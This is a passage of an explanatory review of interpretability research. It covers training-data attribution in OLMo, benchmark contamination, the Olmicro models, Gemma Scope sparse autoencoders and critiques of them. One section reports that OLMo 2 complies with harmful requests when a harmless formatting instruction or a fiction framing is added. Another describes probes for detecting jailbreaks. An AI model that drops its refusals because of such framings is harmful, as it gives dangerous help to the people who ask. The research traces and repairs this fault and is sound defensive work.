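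For 51–59% of the drugs, depending on the form of the questions, the model answered almost the same way about the real name and a made-up one. For another 12–18%, it appeared to rely on the name's ending. The researchers could have run these tests on any chat model, but because Ai2 publishes the training text, they could also count how often each drug appears in it. The model relied more on the ending when a drug was rare in that text. Ai2 reports that Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach found a related pattern with an earlier OLMo model. The more often a fact appears in the training text, the harder it is to make the model forget it. Both results are correlations, like Pythia's multiplication gap.

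Word-for-word search misses rephrased text. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, it did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 points behind a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Longer snippets contain more renamed variables, and each one breaks the match.

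This weakness matters for benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare their models. Developers usually remove only close copies of the test questions from their training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), which Ai2 cites as a use of its data, searched Olmo 3's training data for paraphrased questions. The team converted all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data into lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then found the texts closest to each test question and had a language model judge whether solving one amounted to solving the other. A check of 190 pairs by hand showed that the model missed more duplicates than it wrongly reported.

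They found at least one such duplicate for every question in MBPP, a programming test, and for 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a harder one. The best of the developers' filtering methods they tried would have removed 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of about half the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test. Ai2 has since fixed this.

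To measure how such duplicates affect a score, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, because they found no duplicates of it in Olmo 3's training data. They paraphrased half of its questions, mixed the paraphrases into 10,000 fine-tuning examples, and trained one copy of the model with the paraphrases and one without. On the other half of the questions, which neither copy had seen in any form, the copy trained with the paraphrases scored 11.4 points higher. Two Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points.

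Part of Olmo's gain comes from the clean copy's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0% during fine-tuning. The team gave each question only as many paraphrases as it estimates MBPP questions have in the real data, but it paraphrased so many questions that the paraphrases made up 5% of the fine-tuning set. The effect on real benchmark scores could be smaller. Still, the model in this experiment had mainly learned the style of the test, while a developer would normally interpret improvement on questions it was not trained on as progress in reasoning. Olmo's scores on a second set of detective puzzles did not improve, though they were close to chance from the start.

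Spiesberger and colleagues warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, and that doing so would punish the developers who let others inspect their work.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, combined training data with the methods described earlier for reading activations. They noticed that OLMo 2 refuses a harmful request but sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The checkpoint from before preference training refuses either way, so the compliance must come from something in the 378,341 pairs of answers used for preference training.

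To find the pairs responsible, they described both the change in behaviour and each training pair as a direction in the model's activations. Let $\bar a(p, r)$ be the average activation, at one layer of the earlier checkpoint, while the model reads prompt $p$ and answer $r$. Then

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_{\text{after}}) - \bar a(p, r_{\text{before}}), \qquad v_{\text{pair}} = \bar a(p', r_{\text{preferred}}) - \bar a(p', r_{\text{rejected}})$$

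The first direction leads from the old refusal to the new compliance. The second is the direction in which one training pair pushes the model. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs by how closely their directions matched the first, which took 12 hours on an H100 chip and cost about $30.

In some of the matching pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. These pairs arose unintentionally. Ai2 had collected answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and GPT-4o had sometimes graded the harmful answer higher. Xiao and Aranguri then went back to the earlier checkpoint and repeated the preference training. Leaving out the 30,000 top-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%. This retraining provided evidence of cause, which the similarity between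 directions could not provide alone. The researchers say OLMo was the only recent and competitive model family that came with everything they needed to do it.

Aranguri works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that has since applied the idea to Olmo 3. In *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire claims that it can predict from the preference data which behaviours training will strengthen, before anyone runs the training. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire used Ai2's published data to trace another increase in harmful compliance, this time with requests framed as fiction. The method also revealed that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for. Ai2 is describing a success with its own product, but Goodfire worked with public releases, so others can repeat the work.

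*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports less success. The researchers used four families of methods, including Goodfire's, to score Olmo's fine-tuning examples for several broad behaviours. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and compared the result with removing examples at random. Random removal often worked better. The set-ups differ, since these researchers studied fine-tuning on example answers, while Xiao and Aranguri studied one narrow behaviour in preference training. Perhaps a few thousand bad pairs can explain a narrow fault, while a broad tendency depends on so much of the data that removing any one part makes little difference. Both groups started from checkpoints that are still public, so anyone with enough computing power can test this.

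### How a suite ages, and what Olmicro changes

Pythia's checkpoints haven't changed since 2023, but the models people use have become more capable. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* points out that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, and reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time. Researchers therefore can't use Pythia to study how a model answers exam questions or keeps track of a long document.

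Ai2 released its answer on 30 November 2026. Olmicro is a suite of five fully open base models that follows Pythia's plan with newer methods:

| | Pythia | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | Eight, from 70 million to 12 billion | Five, from 275 million to 2.7 billion |
| Pretraining text | About 300 billion tokens at every size | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens, rising with size |
| Checkpoints | 154 per model | 1,707 in all |
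| Longest input | 2,048 tokens | About 64,000 tokens |
| Layers | All with attention | 20% attention, 80% Gated DeltaNet |

Even the smallest Olmicro model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance, and the largest roughly matches SmolLM3 3B, a good open model of similar size. The checkpoints also cover two later training stages, one on selected text and one on long documents. Researchers can resume training from any checkpoint with a different recipe, as Biderman and colleagues did when they changed the pronouns in the training data.

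Olmicro is less suitable than Pythia for studying the effect of model size. Its larger models were trained on far more text than its smaller ones, so a difference between two finished models may come from size or from the amount of training text. A researcher can compare checkpoints trained on the same amount of text, but the larger model will then be at an earlier point in its training schedule.

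Small models also take little enough compute that some university groups can train their own. Ai2 pretrained the smallest Olmicro in about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, or about 8 chip-days. The two later stages add nearly half as many tokens again, so the complete training probably takes around 12 chip-days. The largest model took about a week on 16 such machines, or $7 \times 16 \times 8 = 896$ chip-days. A group with one such machine could pretrain the smallest model with ten different seeds in under two weeks, while one run of the largest would take about 112 days.

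The new Gated DeltaNet layers may cause trouble for existing research tools. There seems to be no published test yet, so this is an inference from how the layers work. An attention layer gives each earlier token a weight. Researchers can read these weights as a map of which words draw on which, and they can cut a single connection. A Gated DeltaNet layer is recurrent, meaning it processes text from left to right and keeps a running summary of fixed size, which saves memory on long inputs. But the summary mixes information from "Eiffel" with information from "Tower" and everything before them, and the layer has no separate weight for each earlier word that a researcher could read or change.

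Methods that work on the activations between layers should carry over to Olmicro. The Colosseum patch requires only a list of numbers for each token after each layer, which Olmicro has. Refusal directions and sparse autoencoders should also carry over, although researchers have to train a new dictionary for any new model. Attention maps will cover only one layer in five, as will descriptions of circuits as connections between attention heads (the units within an attention layer), such as the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small. To follow a computation through the other layers, researchers would have to patch the running summary itself, and libraries such as TransformerLens would need new hooks for it. Olmicro also lacks positional encodings, which usually give a model each token's position in the text, so parts of known circuits that depend on identifying the previous word would need another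 way to do so.

Ai2 has evidence that details of architecture can matter a good deal. It trained 26 models of 7 billion parameters, differing only in their design, to study how models cope with long inputs. Four common design choices did little harm one at a time, but combining three or more lowered scores on long inputs by up to 47%. The study measured test scores rather than circuits, but a researcher who finds a circuit in Pythia and not in Olmicro still won't know at first whether the cause is the newer text, the longer training or the different layers. Ai2's shorter training runs, also released, compare designs under matched conditions and are probably the best place to start looking.

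## What do released dictionaries such as Gemma Scope provide, and what do their users inherit?

Pythia and OLMo let researchers study a model's training, while Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope lets them read the activations of finished Gemma models. Its dictionaries let a researcher look up which of many thousands of directions an activation contains, without first training a network to find those directions.

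At the word "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt, a single list of numbers has to encode the landmark's identity, its city and country, and probably the language of the sentence. A researcher who already knows what to look for can find a direction by comparing two sets of prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides candidate directions without anyone having to choose the concepts in advance.

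### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ numbers. The SAE's encoder computes a strength for each of $M$ latents, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. Its decoder then adds up the latents' directions in proportion to those strengths, which gives an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

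Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction, and the columns together are the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained their SAEs to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. Without this penalty, the SAE could combine thousands of latents for every activation, and none of them would have to represent anything in particular. If $\lambda$ is too large, the SAE leaves out too much of the activation. Researchers hope that the best way to rebuild activations from a few latents is to find the features the model uses, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

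Early SAEs used a function called ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and penalised the total strength of the latents. That penalty also weakens latents that ought to be strong. Gemma Scope uses a variant called JumpReLU:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every latent has its own threshold $\theta$, which the SAE learns during training. A latent is on only when its value exceeds the threshold, and its value then shows how strongly. With a threshold of 2, a value of 1.9 becomes 0 and a value of 5 stays 5. A tiny change in $\theta$ usually leaves the number of active latents the same, so it doesn't indicate whether training should raise or lower $\theta$. Lieberum and colleagues therefore use an approximate training signal when a value is close to the threshold.

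The encoder and the decoder each hold one number for every combination of a latent and an entry in the activation, so an SAE has about $2Mn$ parameters. The biases and thresholds add less than a tenth of a percent. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, and the smallest Gemma Scope dictionary has 16,384 latents:

$$2 \times 16{,}384 \times 2{,}304 \approx 75 \text{ million}$$

For Gemma 3 27B, with 5,376 numbers per activation, a dictionary of 262,144 latents has

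$$2 \times 262{,}144 \times 5{,}376 \approx 2.8 \text{ billion}$$

parameters. That covers one place in one layer. The model has 62 layers, so one such dictionary per layer comes to about 175 billion parameters, more than six times as many as the model itself.

### What Gemma Scope took to make

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Two are the outputs of the layer's main parts, attention and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The third is the residual stream, the running total that every part adds its output to and all later layers read from. The models have 26 and 42 layers, so two widths at each place make 408 dictionaries. The team released most of them at several levels of sparsity and added some for single layers, bringing the total to more than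 2,000.

Lieberum and colleagues saved the activations to disk before training so that they could train on them repeatedly with different settings. They calculate that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days costs at most a tenth as much as computing them once more. For one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens, with 3,584 four-byte numbers per token, fill about 115 terabytes. All the stored activations together came to about 20 pebibytes.

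Creating Gemma Scope took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, as many as each Pythia model. A fifth of its training compute would therefore train 35 billion parameters on that many tokens, while the eight Pythia sizes total about 25 billion parameters. By this rough estimate, the dictionaries for Gemma 2 took more compute than training one Pythia model of every size.

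Training a single dictionary takes much less compute. Lieberum and colleagues report 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,072 latents, using eight of Google's TPU v3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. The activations must already be stored, and the disks must supply more than a gibibyte per second, but a well-equipped university group could manage this for one layer. It could not easily do so for every layer of several models, which researchers need to follow a feature or a computation from one layer to the next.

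### What Gemma Scope 2 adds

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), an announcement from 19 December 2025, presents dictionaries for the next generation of Gemma models. Producing them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as before, and training over a trillion parameters. The main differences are:

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with every layer covered | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
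| Dictionaries for chat versions | Three layers of the 9B model | Every size, every layer |
| Latents per dictionary | 16,384 to about 1 million | 16,384 to about 1 million |
| Transcoders | Gemma 2 2B only | Every size, every layer |
| Tools that span several layers | None | Crosscoders for every size, cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |

An SAE shows what is present at one point in the model but not how the model computed it. Transcoders address this. A transcoder reads what goes into a layer's MLP and predicts what comes out, again through a small number of active latents. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, also trained a version that passes part of the input straight through:

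$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

The last term handles the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the latents can represent the rest. If a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is also linear. The researcher can then add up the contributions to a latent and trace them backwards, as in Anthropic's circuit-tracing method.

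Some features persist through many layers, and separate SAEs would represent such a feature with a new latent at each layer. A crosscoder is an SAE that rebuilds the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 cover four layers per model. A cross-layer transcoder does the same for MLP computations, but its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. Google provides cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

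For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues further trained the base models' dictionaries on conversations. The prompts came from two public collections of user messages, and Gemma generated the answers.

### From loading a dictionary to testing a latent

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used Gemma Scope 2 to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Chopra is an independent researcher and trained no dictionaries. The procedure was:

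1. Load nine ready-made SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 3 1B: three widths at each of layers 7, 13 and 22.
2. Fine-tune four copies of the model, each on a different task: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, or calling software tools.
3. Run the same test examples through the original and each fine-tuned copy, and compare both the activations and the latents.
4. Find the main directions in which the activations have moved.
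5. Push 500 of the original activations a typical distance along one of these directions, run the encoder again, and record which latents switch on or off.
6. Look up the affected latents on Neuronpedia.

In step 5, a latent $i$ with strength $f_i$ flips if $f_i(x) > 0$ but $f_i(x + \epsilon v) = 0$, or the other way round, where $v$ is the direction and $\epsilon$ the distance. This test needs only the encoder.

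Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public dictionaries, has a page for each latent with the texts that activate it most strongly and a short description. A language model writes the description after reading such texts. Chopra downloaded the descriptions through Neuronpedia's API and had GPT-5.4-mini sort them into categories such as "Safety", "Code" and "Reasoning". Anyone who trained their own dictionary would also have to produce these descriptions, which can cost thousands of dollars for a large dictionary.

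Fine-tuning on logical inference hardly changed the direction of the activations at layer 22. They scored 0.96 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The latents in the widest dictionary scored 0.557. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the same layer without naming a width.) Chopra concludes that fine-tuning rewrites specific features, which a comparison of raw activations does not show.

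The SAEs themselves could also explain the result. A very small shift can turn off a JumpReLU latent that is just above its threshold, so the encoder can turn many small changes into large ones. Google also trained these SAEs on the original model, so part of the difference may come from a dictionary that no longer fits. Chopra looks for directions that flip unusually many latents compared with the other directions of change. Comparing them with random shifts of the same size would help separate these explanations.

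Chopra also reports that training a model to refuse affects early layers more than the other tasks do. One sign is that three directions at layer 7 flipped unusually many latents after refusal training, compared with one for each other task. The similarity scores don't show the same pattern. At layer 7, they were slightly lower, indicating more change, after training on inference (0.874) or mathematics (0.894) than after refusal training (0.898).

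The flip test shows which latents respond to a change in the activations. To find out whether a latent affects the model's answers, researchers use the decoder as well and add the latent's direction to the activation, which they call steering:

$$x' = x + \gamma\, a_{\max}\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $a_{\max}$ is the latent's highest activation in a sample of text, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the push. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applies this test to three latents at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B that were much more active on reasoning text. It sets $\gamma$ to 2 and compares the model's results on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions with and without the push. The experiment ran on a single A100 chip.

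### What the makers decide for their users

Gemma Scope 2 limited Chopra's choice of layers in Gemma 3 1B. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team that made the dictionaries, recommends dictionaries with 262,144 latents and medium sparsity (30 to 60 active latents per token) for most work on behaviour. But the medium setting is available at only four layers of each model, which are a quarter, half, about two thirds and 85% of the way through. In Gemma 3 1B these are layers 7, 13, 17 and 22, and Chopra used three of them. At any other layer, users have to accept about 10 or about 100 active latents. The steering experiment on reasoning used layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, which has no medium setting, and chose the sparser option with 16,384 latents.

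A dictionary's width also affects what a user finds. One latent in a small dictionary may split into several more specific ones in a larger dictionary, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that smaller SAEs completely miss some features that wider ones capture. A researcher who finds no latent for deception in a dictionary of 16,384 latents therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception.

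Users also inherit the training text. Lieberum and colleagues trained the original dictionaries on text like Gemma 1's pretraining data, which Google hasn't released. They trained the SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user messages, not on real conversations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team at Google DeepMind, found in 2025 that further training on conversations made these SAEs noticeably better at picking out harmful requests. Gemma Scope 2 includes this correction, but studies that used the older chat dictionaries did not benefit from it.

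Every SAE also loses part of the activation. Researchers usually measure this by replacing the activations with their reconstructions while the model runs and seeing how much worse it predicts the next token. Errors in the residual stream do more damage than errors in one MLP or attention output, because all later layers read from the stream. Smith and colleagues measured the loss for one practical purpose, detecting harmful requests. They trained simple classifiers on the original activations and on Gemma Scope's reconstructions, then compared their AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Using the reconstructions lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on requests like those in the training set, but by 0.048 on new kinds of requests and new jailbreaks. A user who tests a dictionary only on familiar examples could easily miss that it has discarded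 important information.

A smaller problem is that dictionaries scale their directions differently, which can distort comparisons. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that every direction in Gemma Scope has length 1, while those in Llama Scope, a set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, have lengths from 0.87 to 2.14. Multiplying a direction by 10 and adding it to the model's activations therefore adds a vector of length 10 in Gemma, but one of length 8.7 to 21.4 in Llama. If a paper reports only the multiplier, nobody can reproduce its experiment on Llama exactly.

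### Another seed, another dictionary

The random seed matters for SAEs as well as for language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and text and changed only the seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on one part of Llama 3 8B. They found the same problem in several layers of three models. SAEs with the older ReLU function were more stable than those with TopK, a popular alternative that keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents.

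The 30% figure doesn't transfer directly to Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU, but it is evidence against the idea that an SAE finds a single true list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. The number in a claim such as "Gemma has 14 features for legal language" would then depend partly on the random seed used to train the dictionary.

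*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) makes the instability of SAE latents across training seeds look less serious. The paper estimates how likely each latent is to have a similar counterpart when the SAE is retrained with a new seed. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the wording.

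Even unstable latents can reflect real structure in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues constructed artificial data in which some features occupied several dimensions instead of a single direction. SAEs trained with different seeds found the same space but divided it into different directions, so their individual latents didn't match.

A user who wants to make a claim about one latent should therefore check whether it reappears under other seeds. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for only one combination of width and sparsity, at the four selected layers of each model. For any other combination or layer, the user would have to train another SAE.

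### High scores for models that have learned nothing

Nobody can check millions of latents by hand, so researchers score descriptions of them automatically. In a common test, a language model describes a latent from texts that activate it. A model then receives new texts with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the marked tokens activate the latent. If its judgments are usually correct, the latent counts as interpretable.

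Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to random counterparts that could not have learned anything. They made the counterparts in several ways, including taking Pythia's untrained first checkpoint and replacing each weight matrix with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained SAEs on all of these models and scored 100 latents from each SAE.

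At 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, and common measures of reconstruction were often similar too. The scores differed more in the smallest models, consistent with an earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random one-layer models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word in a trained model's input with new random noise every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

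The control suggests that latents can score highly by responding to particular words. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent that responds to that word, and a description naming the word will earn a high score. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens each latent responds to. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent something more abstract. In the random models, they still responded to only one or a few.

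A good score is therefore evidence that a description fits the texts that activate a latent, but not that the model learned the feature during training or uses it. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every such result with a randomised model. Gemma Scope's users can easily randomise Gemma's weights, but the releases include no dictionaries for a randomised Gemma, so users would have to train their own.

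### Why Google DeepMind gave SAE research lower priority

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs are useful for a task that people care about for its own sake, detecting harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAEs with a linear probe. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. Training one requires labelled examples but very little computing power.

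The team trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks attached and some with harmful-looking text in a harmless task, such as counting the words in it. They then tested the probes on different datasets and on jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected SAEs to do better on these tests, since a classifier built on a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

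The result was the opposite. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect. Single latents did much worse and could not even fit the training examples. Combinations of about 20 latents fitted them but did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. An early version of the training set had questions only among the harmless prompts, and the team noticed because one of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. Fixing the data also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on the new prompts.

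The team decided to give basic research on SAEs lower priority, partly because other groups had reported similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers based on SAEs with simple alternatives and found that the SAEs had no consistent advantage, even for spotting problems in a dataset. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about this research, adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is in practice. The paper isn't fully independent of the team's own study, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

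Smith and colleagues wrote that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but that SAEs remain promising for investigating strange behaviour when researchers don't know what to look for. Chopra's study is an example, since researchers can't train a linear probe for a change that nobody has thought of yet.

The test was limited because the linear probe was almost perfect, so SAEs could at best have equalled it. The task was easier than expected, and other elaborate interpretability methods would have had just as little room to improve on the probe. The losses on new prompts are still informative, because the original activations contained what the classifier needed and the SAEs failed to preserve it.

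*Steering LLMs?* (2026) responds to another negative result, that SAEs steered Gemma poorly on AxBench, a benchmark for controlling what a model writes about. It used the same kind of dictionaries but chose the latents with labelled datasets instead of descriptions written by a language model. The SAEs then steered far better, though still not quite as well as prompting the model. Some of the earlier failure therefore seems to have come from the descriptions. People who search Neuronpedia for a promising description can run into the same problem, because a latent that activates on texts about the sea won't necessarily make the model write about the sea.

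The Google DeepMind team had already become less optimistic about SAEs when it released Gemma Scope 2, which gave university researchers the largest set of dictionaries yet. Basic SAE research had stopped being a priority for the team several months earlier. The post announcing the release repeats this position and offers the dictionaries as a tool for others. McDougall and colleagues say they are more interested in tracing circuits and debugging real behaviour than in new SAE designs.

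### Other dictionaries and cheaper ways to make them

Groups other than Google also release dictionaries. Researchers led by a group at Fudan University made Llama Scope, which covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. EleutherAI has released SAEs for Llama 3 8B and for Pythia, along with training software that Heap and colleagues built on for their experiments. Goodfire's public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B cover one layer of each model, which is enough for steering but not for following a computation through the network.

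Some researchers use several of these sets together. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list studies in which researchers wrote or tested descriptions for latents, including one that used Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and an OpenAI dictionary. Testing a method on dictionaries from different suppliers helps show whether it works in general or only on one company's SAEs.

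Alibaba Cloud presents Qwen-Scope, a toolkit for Qwen, the model family that appears most often in recent papers. It covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, and Alibaba promotes it for controlling outputs and improving training data as well as for research. Neuronpedia also hosts the dictionaries, but its *Qwen Scope* page says that live inference is not enabled for them. Visitors can browse the latents, but they can't enter their own sentence and see which ones become active.

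Smaller groups fill some of the gaps. *REINS-SAE* provides dictionaries for two Qwen3.5 base models, made for a paper on refusal that EMNLP 2026 accepted. The repository contains the SAE weights but not the text used to train them. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a much larger model, with 40,960 latents per layer. To keep costs down, its maker trained each SAE on only 110 million tokens, all from programming, compared with 4 to 16 billion for Gemma Scope. By the maker's own measure, the versions trained on only the first 50 million tokens do better on the model's reasoning text. Further training on code apparently made the dictionaries worse on other kinds of text, so they are a poor choice for studying medical advice, for example.

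Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, look for savings in the number of dictionaries. Neighbouring layers of a model often have similar activations, so these researchers, from the University of Milan-Bicocca and the London School of Economics, train one SAE for a whole group of layers. If computing the activations costs $A$ and training one SAE costs $T$, the saving for a model with $L$ layers in $G$ groups is

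$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{A + GT}{A + LT}$$

Halving the number of SAEs saves almost half the total compute if training takes most of it, and much less if computing the activations does. The method groups layers by measuring the angle between their activations and repeatedly merging the most similar ones. It uses the smallest number of groups that keeps the average of each group's largest angle below a set limit.

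On three Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, the method cut the computation needed for training by up to 50%. Its reconstructions were slightly worse than those from one SAE per layer, but its latents scored about as well for interpretability. It also did better than giving every layer a smaller SAE with the same total computation. In the 1-billion-parameter model, replacing activations with the method's reconstructions raised the prediction error by 6.4%, compared with 8.1% for the smaller SAEs.

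Nobody seems to have tested Group-SAE on a model as large as Gemma 3 27B. Another way to save compute is to start from an existing dictionary, which Google has already done at that size. Smith and colleagues found that adapting an SAE to chat data worked about as well as training a new one, and McDougall and colleagues made all their chat dictionaries this way. A university group that fine-tunes Gemma could do the same with Google's SAEs. The adapted dictionary would fit the new model better than frozen ones like those in Chopra's study, but its latents could change during the extra training, so the labels on Neuronpedia might no longer describe them.

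## How is the work divided between universities and frontier labs?

Google DeepMind made Gemma Scope, and many of the people who have since tested, criticised or adapted such dictionaries work elsewhere. Labs were also the first to apply each of three well-known methods to a large commercial model. But two of these, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, build on work that people outside the labs had already done on small public models. Only the third, from July 2026, went from a closed model to open ones. Like the split over Gemma Scope, this fits a common picture of the field, in which frontier labs invent methods on their closed models and academics repeat them on small open ones.

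### Sparse autoencoders: Pythia before Claude

Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders back to a 1996 study by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, two vision scientists at Cornell, and to later work on sparse coding. Olshausen and Field trained a model to rebuild small patches of photographs from a few active elements, and the elements came to resemble the edge detectors in the brain's visual cortex.

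Two groups applied SAEs to language models within weeks of each other in 2023. In September, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published dictionaries for Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters, which EleutherAI had built to resemble real language models. The researchers worked mainly at EleutherAI, the research training programme MATS and Apollo Research. None of them belonged to a frontier lab, and most were not at a university. In October, Anthropic published a study of a toy model with a single layer, which it had trained for the purpose.

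In May 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed commercial model. No outsider could have done this, because it required access to the model's activations and a great deal of computing power. Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope dictionaries two months later, and most academics who study SAEs have since used public dictionaries or trained their own on open models.

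Much of the criticism in the previous section came from these users. The study of random seeds came from EleutherAI, the comparison with untrained models from the University of Bristol, and the comparison with simple classifiers mainly from MIT. These results concern SAEs in general, so they are a reason to doubt that Anthropic's 34 million latents are the only way to divide up Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. But nobody outside Anthropic can check this by training a second dictionary on that model and counting how many latents reappear.

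### Circuit tracing: a method that went both ways

Anthropic presented circuit tracing in March 2025 with a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders and drew a graph of which latents contributed to which others on a given prompt. In one graph, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated latents for Texas, which then contributed to the answer, "Austin".

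In a 2024 paper, Jacob Dunefsky of Yale, Philippe Chlenski of Columbia and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team for language models, showed that transcoders were useful for tracing circuits in GPT-2 Small. Anthropic then extended the design so that a latent could write to every later layer, and trained it on a far larger model.

The public tool followed in May 2025. Michael Hanna, then a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it during a fellowship at Anthropic, and Neuronpedia built a web page where users can draw graphs without programming. The tool initially supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma transcoders came from Google's Gemma Scope, so anyone using the tool on Gemma was applying Anthropic's method to Google's model and transcoders.

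The Claude study had found that Haiku chose a rhyme before it began writing the line. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Anthropic's Emmanuel Ameisen used the same approach to look for similar planning in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models planned more. Some wrote "an" instead of "a" because they already represented the word "accountant", but even the largest seldom planned a whole rhyming line. The Claude study covered one model of undisclosed size, so it could not have shown how planning depends on size.

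### The Jacobian lens: from Claude to Qwen in weeks

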